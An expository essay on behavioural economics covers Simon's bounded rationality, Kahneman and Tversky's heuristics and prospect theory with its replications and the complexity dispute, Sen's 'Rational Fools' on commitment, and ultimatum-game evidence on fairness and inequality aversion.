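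In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) answered that the assumptions are themselves predictions about what people and firms do, which researchers can check by watching them make decisions. "But we do have microscopes", he wrote of such observation. He also joked that economists who insist that everyone maximizes become satisficers when they evaluate their own theories.

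He then argued that market data give maximization less support than economists supposed. They often cite as evidence that people buy less of a good when its price rises. Yet someone who always spends ten francs a week on wine, without comparing it to anything else, will also buy half as much when the price doubles. Simon quoted Gary Becker, a leading defender of the maximizing theory, who had shown in 1962 that many decision rules, including irrational ones, produce this drop in purchases when prices rise. Simon added that nobody had directly observed firms producing up to the point where the cost of one more unit equals the revenue from it, as the theory requires.

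But if both theories predict the same market data, an economist who cares only about markets has no reason to give up the simpler one. Simon accepted that the usual theory might be adequate for stable economies close to competitive equilibrium, but he thought it failed where uncertainty is important or where a few firms try to outguess one another.

### Engineers and lawyers

Simon had said little about the particular mistakes people make. The Israeli psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began studying them around 1970 and argued that people often judge probabilities using heuristics, simple rules that replace a full calculation.

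In an experiment Kahneman and Tversky published in 1973, subjects read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a file on 100 professionals. Kahneman and Tversky told one group that the file covered 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told the other group the reverse. One sketch described Jack, a careful man of 45 with no interest in politics, who enjoyed carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. Subjects estimated the probability that each person was an engineer. Over five sketches, the average answer was 50 per cent in the group told of 30 engineers and 55 per cent in the group told of 70.

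The answers should have been much further apart. By Bayes's rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{engineer} \mid \text{sketch})}{P(\text{lawyer} \mid \text{sketch})} = \frac{P(\text{sketch} \mid \text{engineer})}{P(\text{sketch} \mid \text{lawyer})} \times \frac{P(\text{engineer})}{P(\text{lawyer})}.$$

Both groups read the same sketches, so only the ratio of engineers to lawyers differed. It was 30/70 for one group and 70/30 for the other, about 5.4 times as large. If 50 per cent is the right answer when there are 30 engineers, about 84 per cent is right when there are 70. Subjects used these proportions correctly when they had no sketch, answering 30 or 70 per cent. But when they read about a man whose description fitted either profession equally well, the median answer in both groups was 50 per cent. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people judge how likely someone is to be an engineer by how closely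 he resembles a typical one.

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that subjects had only the experimenters' word that the sketches were a random sample. In 1988 he and two colleagues let subjects draw the sketches from an urn, and their answers came closer to Bayes's rule. He also argued that a question about Jack alone has no correct answer if probabilities are long-run frequencies, which is a respectable view. Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that even in the urn study, the answers for every informative sketch still erred in the direction they had predicted. They added that people constantly act on beliefs about single events. Despite Gigerenzer's second argument, the original experiment still counts against economic man, because Savage's theory requires a person to assign probabilities to single events and revise them by Bayes's rule.

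### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, studied choices in which the probabilities are given. They asked students and university faculty which of two options they would take. The amounts below are in Israeli pounds; the median family then took home about 3,000 a month. Each row shows the answers of 95 respondents.

| | First option | Second option | Took the first | Took the second |
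|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 3 | 0.80 chance of winning 4,000 | 3,000 for sure | 20% | 80% |
| Problem 4 | 0.20 chance of winning 4,000 | 0.25 chance of winning 3,000 | 65% | 35% |
| Problem 3 with losses | 0.80 chance of losing 4,000 | Sure loss of 3,000 | 92% | 8% |
| Problem 4 with losses | 0.20 chance of losing 4,000 | 0.25 chance of losing 3,000 | 42% | 58% |

Problem 4 is Problem 3 with both chances divided by four, so the independence axiom requires the same choice in each, as in Allais's second example. More than half the respondents switched. When losses replaced the gains, the majority preference reversed in both problems, although the majority in the loss version of Problem 4 was not statistically significant. A general preference for certainty cannot explain these results, since nearly everyone refused the certain loss.

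The choices were hypothetical. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged this problem but thought the alternatives had serious drawbacks too. Field data allow only crude tests, and laboratory gambles usually involve small sums and much repetition.

Their theory changes expected utility in three ways. First, people value gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, instead of final wealth. In one experiment, respondents imagined receiving 1,000 and then chose between a sure 500 more and an even chance of 1,000 more, and 84 per cent took the sure 500. Others imagined receiving 2,000 and chose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000, and 69 per cent gambled. Both groups faced the same choice of final outcomes, either 1,500 for sure or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000.

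A value function $v$ then gives the worth of each gain or loss. It flattens in both directions, so the step from 100 to 200 counts for more than the step from 1,100 to 1,200. This makes people cautious about gains and inclined to gamble over losses. The function is also steeper for losses than for gains, which is why most people refuse an even bet to win or lose the same amount.

Finally, each probability $p$ is replaced by a decision weight $\pi(p)$. An option that pays $x$ with probability $p$, $y$ with probability $q$ and otherwise nothing is worth

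$$V = \pi(p)\,v(x) + \pi(q)\,v(y).$$

(A slightly different formula applies when the person is certain to win something or certain to lose something.) People give small probabilities more weight than their size warrants, and moderate and large ones less. In the survey, 72 per cent preferred a 0.001 chance of winning 5,000 to a sure 5, and 83 per cent preferred a sure loss of 5 to a 0.001 chance of losing 5,000. The same person can therefore buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Decision weights do not measure beliefs, so someone may agree that a coin has an even chance of landing heads and still give that chance a weight below one half.

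Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated these functions from the choices of 25 graduate students, using

$$v(x) = x^{0.88}, \qquad w(p) = \frac{p^{0.61}}{\left(p^{0.61} + (1-p)^{0.61}\right)^{1/0.61}}$$

for gains, where $w$ is the new weighting function. With these median estimates, the weights of 0.80, 0.20 and 0.25 are about 0.61, 0.26 and 0.29, and 4,000 is worth about 1.29 times as much as 3,000. If we count the value of 3,000 as 1, the options come out as follows.

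| | Chance of 4,000 | Alternative with 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 3 | 0.61 × 1.29 ≈ 0.78 | 1 |
| Problem 4 | 0.26 × 1.29 ≈ 0.34 | 0.29 |

The formula predicts both majority choices. The weights cause the switch, because if the stated probabilities replaced them, the same value function would favour the chance of 4,000 both times (0.80 × 1.29 is about 1.03). The 1992 estimates for losses also predict the majority choice in both loss problems.

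### Why the 1992 version replaced the first

The original theory weighted each probability separately, which could make a worse lottery look better. For example, nobody should prefer a lottery with a 0.1 chance of 100 and a 0.1 chance of 99 to one with a 0.2 chance of 100. But the two separate chances of 0.1 get a total weight of about 0.37, while the single chance of 0.2 gets 0.26. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky avoided this result by assuming that people notice and discard such options before evaluating the rest, an assumption that some economists criticized.

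The new version adopts an idea that the Australian economist John Quiggin published in 1982. The weight of a prize is the weight of the chance of winning at least that much minus the weight of the chance of winning more. In the example, 100 gets 0.19 and 99 gets 0.26 − 0.19 = 0.07, so the worse lottery is valued slightly below the better one. The 1992 theory also covers events without stated probabilities, such as draws from Ellsberg's urn, and options with any number of outcomes, whereas the first version handled at most two besides zero. Tversky and Kahneman admitted that it can no longer explain cases in which people choose the worse lottery because its inferiority is hard to see.

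Both versions describe how people choose, not how they ought to choose. Kahneman and Tversky called some of the consequences "normatively unacceptable" and expected people to correct such choices when they noticed the inconsistency.

### Replications and the dispute over complexity

In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the 1979 survey with 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing little besides the currencies. The results held for 94 per cent of the items, though some effects were weaker than in the original. This is strong evidence that the pattern of answers is real and not peculiar to the original respondents. But the choices were again hypothetical, and a replication cannot show that people choose this way for the reasons prospect theory gives.

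Ryan Oprea, an economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, proposed a different reason, close to Simon's. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024), Oprea asked people to put a dollar value on sets of 100 boxes, for example 90 boxes with $25 in each and 10 empty ones. In the lottery version, subjects got the contents of one random box. In the "mirror" version, they got the total contents of all the boxes divided by 100, so the example set paid $22.50 for certain and any other valuation was a mistake.

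Subjects nevertheless overvalued mirrors with few full boxes and undervalued those with many, much as they did with lotteries. In the main experiment, with 184 subjects, this pattern and its reverse for losses were about 97 per cent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was about 80 per cent as strong. Subjects who showed the patterns more in mirrors also tended to show them more in lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62. Oprea concluded that much of what prospect theory describes comes from the difficulty of working out what such options are worth, and reveals little about people's attitudes to risk.

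In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* (2025), Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data and attributed the results to a confusing experiment. Three-quarters of the subjects had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The rest mostly valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn added that 21 per cent of subjects had valued a 10 per cent chance of $25 above a 90 per cent chance of the same sum, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier studies. Careless answers can also produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. A 10 per cent chance of $25 has an expected value of $2.50, near the bottom of a scale that runs to $25, so someone who answers at random will usually overvalue it.

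Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the questions were meant to train subjects, who improved as they went along. Oprea also objected that the critics had reported medians. Judged by means, even the subjects who made no errors misvalued mirrors in the direction of prospect theory, and about three-quarters of all deviations went that way. This reply is only partly convincing, because a few careless answers shift a mean far more than a median. However, a median can equal the correct value even if nearly half the subjects are wrong.

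A choice between two options avoids the problem with the scale, because random answers would push the result towards an even split and so cannot produce the 80 and 65 per cent majorities in Problems 3 and 4. Experiments that offer such choices with mirrors have so far produced conflicting results. Oprea cites one by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose between mirrors almost exactly as they chose between lotteries, but Data Colada reports that Wu found large differences.

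Peter Wakker, who wrote a textbook on prospect theory, accepted Oprea's basic finding but rejected the conclusion drawn from it. In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (2025), he pointed out that Kahneman and Tversky had derived their value function from general facts about perception, such as how people judge temperature and brightness, and had never limited it to risk or called it rational. On this view, complexity helps to explain prospect theory and is no reason to abandon it. That seems right if the theory is meant to describe choices, but Oprea's finding would matter more to an economist who wanted to treat people's decision weights as tastes and design policy to satisfy them.

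Such an economist needs a way to tell a mistake from a preference. In 2026 Bernheim and colleagues tested whether people's stated uncertainty about a decision reliably indicates that they could have chosen better. They used choices between lotteries, including pairs built like Problems 3 and 4. *Note on When are Decisions Improvable*, which discusses their study, distinguishes two things a subject may mean when he says how certain he is: that he made the best decision, or that the lottery will pay him.

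## Self-interest and commitment: Sen's "Rational Fools" and the replies, 1977 to now

Simon, Kahneman and Tversky studied how well people choose and said much less about what people want. The Indian economist Amartya Sen took up that question in a lecture at Oxford in October 1976. The published version, *Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977), starts from Edgeworth's "first principle" of economics, that "every agent is actuated only by self-interest".

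Edgeworth called the actual man of his century "an impure egoist, a mixed utilitarian", but he thought pure egoism was close enough to the truth in war and trade, where nobody tries to maximize everyone's happiness. Sen replied that most motives lie between pure egoism and concern for everyone. People also act for their families, friends, neighbours and social class, including in business.

Sen thought economists kept assuming egoism partly because of the question they were asking. Since Adam Smith, theorists had wanted to know whether self-seeking people, guided only by prices, could produce an orderly and even a good result. Answering that question requires assuming that people are self-seeking, whether or not they are. This justifies the assumption for that purpose but gives no reason to think it describes an actual economy.

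### Egoism by definition

The method of revealed preference can make egoism seem true of everyone. If a nurse gives a month's pay to a famine fund, an economist using the method assigns a higher utility to giving the money than to keeping it, and concludes that she maximized her own utility. The economist would conclude the same if the nurse had kept the money. Sen wrote that a consistent person will appear to maximize his own utility whether he is a single-minded egoist, "a raving altruist" or a class-conscious militant.

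This is harmless as long as "utility" is only a number that represents choices. But it is a mistake to then read the word in its ordinary sense, as welfare, and conclude that the nurse gave the money for her own benefit. She may have done so, but her choice is not evidence that she did.

### Sympathy and commitment

Sen distinguished two ways of caring about other people, sympathy and commitment. You feel sympathy when someone else's suffering lowers your own welfare, as when hearing that a person is being tortured makes you sick. It is commitment if the torture does not make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it. Sen considered action from sympathy egoistic in an important sense, since relieving the other person's pain also relieves your own.

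Sen defined commitment as choosing an act that one expects to yield less personal welfare than another available act. Someone who harms himself by miscalculating is therefore not acting from commitment. Sen also allowed a wider definition, which includes a person who happens to gain by doing his duty but would have done it even if it had made him worse off. It is hard to tell whether he would have, even for the person himself.

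Sen illustrated the difference between sympathy and commitment with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first complains that this is unfair. When the second asks which he would have taken, he says the small one, and the second replies that he has it. If the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy, because he enjoys the other's pleasure, he has lost nothing. Sen took his anger as a sign that he would have acted from commitment. The economist Geoffrey Brennan doubted that the story shows this. Peacock has suggested that the boy is following a norm, which would explain his anger at a companion who ignores it.

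Economists have found sympathy easier to accept than commitment. Gary Becker let a person's utility depend on other people's consumption. Osmani observes in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* that this covers sympathy but still leaves the person maximizing his own welfare. Sen later agreed that an extended version of the usual theory could include sympathy.

Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that this concedes too much. Someone who did nothing to help a sick friend may still be glad when the friend recovers. Sympathy of this kind is only a feeling, so it need not affect any choice. Even when sympathy leads to action, the person may not be acting in order to feel better. A man who visits a sick neighbour may feel better for it without having gone for that reason, and an evening at the cinema might have pleased him more. On Peacock's reading,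 sympathy and commitment differ in the person's reason for acting, and comparing the welfare he expects from each option will not always distinguish them.

### Why one ordering is not enough

Sen wrote that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". Economists who use people's choices to judge their welfare need the two to coincide. Sen mentioned shoppers who boycotted South African avocados. An observer who equates choice with welfare will infer that such a shopper is better off without avocados, even if he likes them and is giving them up to protest against apartheid. The usual argument that free exchange leaves both sides better off depends on the same inference.

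The theory gives each person one preference ordering, which is supposed to represent his interests, his welfare, his view of what he should do and his actual choices. Sen thought that someone who saw no difference between these would be "a bit of a fool", hence the title. John Harsanyi had already given each person two orderings, one for his subjective preferences and one for the ethical preferences he forms from an impartial point of view. Sen thought two were still too few, because a striker who loses pay out of loyalty to his union is pursuing neither his own welfare nor everyone's.

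Sen proposed ranking a person's rankings of actions. A person might rank actions by his welfare, by his welfare with sympathy left out, by what he in fact chooses, and by his moral views. The person can then say which of these rankings it would be better to act on. People already do something like this when they wish they liked vegetarian food more or smoking less. Choices can reveal at most the third ranking, so Sen thought economists would also have to use introspection and discussion.

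His main application was the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose a selfish or an unselfish action without knowing what the other will do. In the following example, the first number in each cell is the row player's welfare and the second is the column player's.

| | Other player unselfish | Other player selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Unselfish** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Selfish** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

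A player gets one unit more by being selfish, whatever the other player does. Two players who reason this way get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each. Suppose instead that they act as if they ranked the outcomes differently.

| Ranking the player acts on | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His own welfare | Only he is selfish | Neither is selfish | Both are selfish | Only the other is selfish |
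| "Assurance" | Neither is selfish | Only he is selfish | Both are selfish | Only the other is selfish |
| "Other-regarding" | Neither is selfish | Only the other is selfish | Only he is selfish | Both are selfish |

A player who acts on the assurance ranking behaves unselfishly if he expects the other player to do so, while one who acts on the other-regarding ranking behaves unselfishly whatever he expects. If both players act on either of these rankings, and trust each other in the case of assurance, each gets 3. Both are then better off, judged by their actual preferences, than if they had both acted on those preferences.

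Sen pointed out that people in experiments often choose the unselfish action. Some game theorists attributed this to a lack of intelligence. Sen suggested that the players might be more sophisticated than the theory, and might be asking which preferences they would like everyone to act on. But a player who reasons this way still gets 1 instead of 2 if the other stays selfish, so he needs a reason other than his own welfare to be unselfish. A ranking of rankings also does not determine what anyone will do. The blog essay *Amartya Sen's commitments* endorses Sen's approach but notes that there is still no good theory of how people combine principles, loyalties and self-interest into a decision.

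### Voting, public goods and work

Sen conceded that commitment has little influence on most shopping. He thought it mattered more for public goods, such as roads and street lighting, which many people can use at once. If a town charges each resident for a new park according to the benefit he reports, a self-interested resident will understate it, and the town may reject a park that is worth building. Economists had designed payment schemes to make honesty profitable, but Sen doubted that people lie whenever they would gain by it. He illustrated how strange such behaviour would be with a stranger who asks a local man the way to the station. The local man points to the post office instead and asks him to post a letter on the way, and the stranger agrees, intending to open it and look for valuables.

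One vote almost never decides a large election, so a self-interested person should not spend even a little time voting, yet turnout is often high. Sen suggested that many voters just want to record their true preference. At work, no employer can supervise everyone closely enough to reward effort at every moment, so firms rely on employees' attitudes towards their jobs. Sen was convinced that such attitudes had much to do with Britain's economic difficulties in the 1970s, though he offered no measurements. The three examples show that narrow self-interest is a poor starting assumption in these areas, but they don't prove that people act from commitment, since some may vote or work hard because they enjoy it or fear disapproval.

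### Hausman and Pettit

The American philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in 2005 that economists can keep a single ordering if they use "preference" to mean a person's ranking of options that takes into account everything he cares about, including his commitments. The avocado boycotter then prefers not to buy, so economists need not say that he chooses against his preferences. Hausman agreed with Sen that such a ranking does not measure welfare.

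This seems the better vocabulary for predicting choices, but difficulties remain. Osmani retells Sen's later example of a guest who declines the last apple on the table, so as not to seem greedy, but takes one when there are several. He chooses nothing over an apple in the first case and an apple over nothing in the second, which violates the Weak Axiom. A defender of the single ranking can answer that taking the last apple is a different option from taking one of many. But if any change of circumstances can make an option different, no pair of choices is ever inconsistent. The economist therefore has to decide beforehand which differences matter, which requires some knowledge of manners and motives.

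The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit also objected, but to a later version of Sen's theory. In 1985 Sen had separated three assumptions about economic man: that his welfare depends only on his own consumption and circumstances, that his only goal is his own welfare, and that he always acts on his own goals. Sen held that commitment could violate even the last. Pettit found this hard to understand, because acting deliberately means having some goal and believing that the action serves it.

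An example from *Rational Fools* illustrates the problem. In a play by Bernard Shaw, Richard Dudgeon lets soldiers take him to be hanged in another man's place. He insists that he did it for neither love nor interest, and that he simply could not put another man's neck in the noose. Pettit can say that Dudgeon's goal was to avoid putting it there.

Sen answered with the case of an airline passenger who lowers his window blind so that his neighbour can play a computer game. The passenger is following a rule of considerate behaviour. He has not adopted his neighbour's goal, since he considers the game a waste of time. Pettit could again reply that being considerate is itself a goal, and he seems to be right about the use of the word. But a rule can work differently from an ordinary goal. A man whose goal is that people keep their promises should break one of his own if this would stop two others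 from breaking theirs, whereas a man who follows the rule of keeping his promises would keep his even then. An economist can represent both men as pursuing goals, provided he allows goals such as "that I keep my promise", which concern the agent's own conduct as well as the result.

### The ultimatum game

In 1982 Werner Güth and two colleagues in Cologne published an experiment that tests self-interest more directly than Sen's examples do. A proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, they split it as proposed, and if he refuses, both get nothing. If both players care only about money, the responder will take any positive amount, and a proposer who expects this will offer the smallest sum possible. In the first round, with 21 pairs of economics students and sums of 4 to 10 marks, the most common offer was half and the average was 37 per cent. When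 the students played again a week later, the average fell to 32 per cent, and responders refused some positive offers.

Many later experiments have confirmed the pattern. Schank and Miller (2026) summarize several meta-analyses in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*. Proposers offer 41.5 per cent of the sum on average, the lowest offer responders will accept averages 27.1 per cent, and responders refuse 16 per cent of offers. In data from 97 studies, the most common offer is half the sum, and fewer than 4 per cent of offers are a tenth or less.

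Offers in the ultimatum game are, on their own, weak evidence of generosity. *Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game* reports that in rich Western societies, responders refuse offers below 20 per cent about half the time and nearly always accept 40 per cent or more. A proposer who offers 1 out of 10 can therefore expect about 4.50, while one who offers 4 can expect nearly 6, so even a greedy proposer does better by offering 4. The refusals are harder to reconcile with self-interest, because the responder gives up money and gets nothing in return.

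Most of the subjects were students, so Joseph Henrich and colleagues took the game to fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In their results, published in 2001, players usually divided a sum worth a day or two's wages. According to *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025), the Machiguenga of Peru offered about a quarter on average, and responders refused fewer than 5 per cent of offers. Among the Aché of Paraguay, who share meat equally regardless of who caught it, the most common offer was half and nobody refused. The Hadza of Tanzania refused 24 per cent of all offers and 43 per cent of offers of a fifth or less.

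The meta-analysis *Social preferences across different populations* notes that offers tended to be higher in societies with more exposure to markets. This counts against the view that markets make people selfish, though a correlation across fifteen societies cannot establish the cause. Machiguenga and Tsimané responders refused almost nothing, much as economic man would, but no society fitted the economic man prediction for both proposers and responders.

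### Putting fairness into the utility function

Economists soon found ways to describe such results without giving up maximization. In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people dislike inequality. If a player gets $x$ and the other gets $y$, his utility is

$$U = x - \alpha \max(y - x,\, 0) - \beta \max(x - y,\, 0),$$

where $\alpha$ measures his dislike of being behind and $\beta$ his dislike of being ahead. A responder offered 2 out of 10 would be 6 behind, so accepting is worth $2 - 6\alpha$ to him. Refusing leaves both players with nothing and is worth 0. He therefore refuses if $\alpha$ is greater than 1/3. With $\alpha = 1$ he refuses anything below about 3.33. However large $\alpha$ is, he accepts half, which fits the finding that people almost never refuse an equal split.

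Whether this captures commitment depends on what the formula represents. Sen noted that sympathy can also be negative, when another person's good fortune lowers one's welfare, and that "antipathy" would be a better name for this. If $-6\alpha$ stands for the responder's resentment at getting 2 while the other gets 8, he refuses because accepting would make him feel worse than getting nothing, which is self-interest in a broad sense. Another responder might be happy to have the money but refuse because he thinks people should not accept such offers. He is acting from commitment, but an economist who sees only his refusal will give him the same $\alpha$, and the formula will then be wrong about his welfare even though it can predict what he does.

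Some results contradict the predictions of Fehr and Schmidt's formula. Since the formula is proportional to the sums involved, a responder who refuses 2 out of 10 should also refuse 2,000 out of 10,000. But when Steffen Andersen and colleagues varied the stakes in India from 20 to 20,000 rupees, responders became less likely to refuse low offers as the sums grew. With the values Fehr and Schmidt allowed for $\beta$, nobody should refuse an offer of more than half. Henrich and colleagues found people who did among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, possibly because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation.

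The formula also does not account for what else the proposer could have offered. In 2003 Armin Falk, Fehr and Urs Fischbacher let proposers choose between just two offers. Responders refused 2 out of 10 about 44 per cent of the time when the other possible offer was 5, but about 9 per cent of the time when it was nothing. Accepting and refusing led to the same payoffs in both cases, so a dislike of unequal payoffs cannot explain the difference.

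In the impunity game, a variant of the ultimatum game, a responder who refuses loses his own share while the proposer keeps the rest. Refusing 2 out of 10 then leaves him 8 behind instead of 6, so someone who dislikes being behind should always accept. Capraro and Rodriguez Lara (2025) report that people still set minimum acceptable offers well above what self-interest predicts, though lower than in the ultimatum game. Commitment could explain this, since a person may refuse an insulting offer on principle even when he cannot punish anyone, but anger could explain it too.

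Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, add a moral term to Fehr and Schmidt's function, so that players also weigh what they would get if the other person followed the same strategy, much as Sen imagined in the prisoner's dilemma. A player refuses positive offers only if he dislikes being behind, a dislike that Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe call spite. When spite is small, a stronger moral concern makes him refuse more offers. Using estimates from an earlier experiment, they predict that two kinds of people will refuse low offers: those who give away a substantial share of a sum when free to divide it as they like, and those who give nothing.
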